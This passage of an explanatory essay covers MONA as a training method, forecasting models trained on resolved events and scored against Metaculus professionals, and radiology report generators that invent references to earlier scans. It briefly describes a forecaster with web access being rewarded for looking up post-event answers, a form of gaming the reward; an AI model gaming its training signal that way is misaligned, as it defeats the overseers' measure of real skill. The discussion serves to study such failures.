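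A model trained with MONA also misses some of what it could learn from outcomes. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intend it for much more capable ones.

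### Forecasters trained on resolved events

Developers can use forecasting to train language models on large numbers of real outcomes. They take questions whose answers became known after the model's training data ended, ask the model for a probability, and score that probability against what happened. Log-loss penalises overconfidence. If 70 of 100 events happen, a model that gives each event a 70% probability has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives each 99% has an average loss of 1.39. Human raters could easily favour the second model because it sounds more confident.

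Leaks are a danger here, as with the employment tribunals. If the model can search the web and finds an article written after the event, training will reward it for looking up the answer. Many questions also depend on the same few events. A thousand questions about one election give far less information than a thousand unrelated ones, and a model could do well on all of them by making one lucky assumption.

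As with cancer risk, people can check these forecasts only in large sets, but the results often arrive within weeks or months instead of years. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question, and their lead had shown no clear trend over the previous three quarters.

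Metaculus bases its points on the logarithm of the probability a team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means the leading team gave that outcome about 22% more probability than the other team did, such as 61% instead of 50%.

According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview written before the summer 2026 results, the professionals had beaten the bots in every comparison so far. Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led again on questions from May to August 2026, but by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Wilson describes a similarly small gap in the spring tournament, where 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus.

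Individual bots have also caught up with the public. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a bot in 33rd place among 1,130 human entrants in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest. AI systems took the top two places that September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses another benchmark to compare AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this kind of result. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points to professionals' earlier large leads in Metaculus tournaments, though Wilson's figures for 2026 make that point out of date. It also argues that an AI tied to market prices has to change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market overreacts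 to news.

A forecasting bot can legitimately use a market price, which is available before the event and usually informative. But a bot that only repeats the price has learned little about the event, much as a model that copies a radiologist has learned little about the disease. Researchers could measure how much a bot adds by comparing its forecasts with the market price, or by withholding the price from it.

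The tournaments can't show how much of the progress came from training on resolved events, because they compare finished systems whose underlying models and search tools also improved during the year. They do show that people can measure a forecaster's accuracy without being able to check its individual answers.

### Facts that are missing from the input

Training a model to write reports can teach it to invent facts if the reports it learns from contain facts absent from its input. Unlike a forecaster, which can express what it doesn't know as a probability, the model usually has to commit to a statement. For example, radiologists often write with earlier scans in front of them, as the comparison of labels from images and reports showed. A model that learns from their reports but receives only the latest X-ray can learn to refer to earlier scans it hasn't seen.

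*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) searched a standard collection of about 227,000 chest X-ray reports for 18 words that usually signal a comparison with an earlier X-ray. At least one of the words appeared in 76.3% of the reports. That figure somewhat overstates the share of reports that make a comparison, since "change" can also describe a worn spine, but "unchanged" alone appeared in 28.5%.

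If an image doesn't show whether the radiologist wrote "unchanged", a report generator minimises its loss by giving the word a probability of about how often it occurs in such reports. If it then samples words according to their probabilities, it will describe patients as unchanged about 28.5% of the time, including patients who have never had an X-ray before. The generator has learned its task correctly, but the task is flawed because it requires reproducing a comparison without access to both scans.

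Ramesh and colleagues trained a model to delete such references from the reports, which cut the number of signal words by 68%. They then retrained a generator on the edited collection. The generator's best score on their best-known measure of similarity to reference reports rose from 0.229 to 0.235. The gain is small, and experts had removed comparisons from the test reports too, which favours a generator that makes none. They did not count how many false comparisons the new generator still produced.

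Deleting comparisons with prior exams can also remove facts about the present. If a report describes the heart size as stable, a reader who sees only the new image still needs to know whether the heart is enlarged. Some edited sentences lost their verb and conveyed no information. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) uses GPT-4 to separate lines that only make a comparison from lines that also describe the current image, and rewrites the second kind to keep the description. The method then trains the generator to prefer reports without the comparisons.

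*Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) instead adjusts the generator's internal activity while it writes, which requires no retraining. One measure of success is the share of a report made up of words such as "previous" and "again seen". A lower share means fewer invented comparisons, but this doesn't measure whether the rest of the report is true, so the researchers measure clinical accuracy separately.

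Suppression makes sense when there is no earlier scan. But for patients in follow-up, doctors most want to know whether the disease is getting better or worse, and suppression discards that information. The alternative is to supply the earlier scans, as Kang and colleagues did. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) covers a growing number of generators built this way. The generator can then base a comparison on the scans rather than on a guess, and a radiologist can check it.

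The generator may not use additional input well. A scan from last week may show a sudden change, while one from five years ago may show that a shadow is old and harmless. *TALON* (2026) therefore compares the new X-ray with each earlier one separately and estimates which matter. It uses the same system for patients with many earlier scans and for those with none, for whom the generator must learn not to make comparisons.
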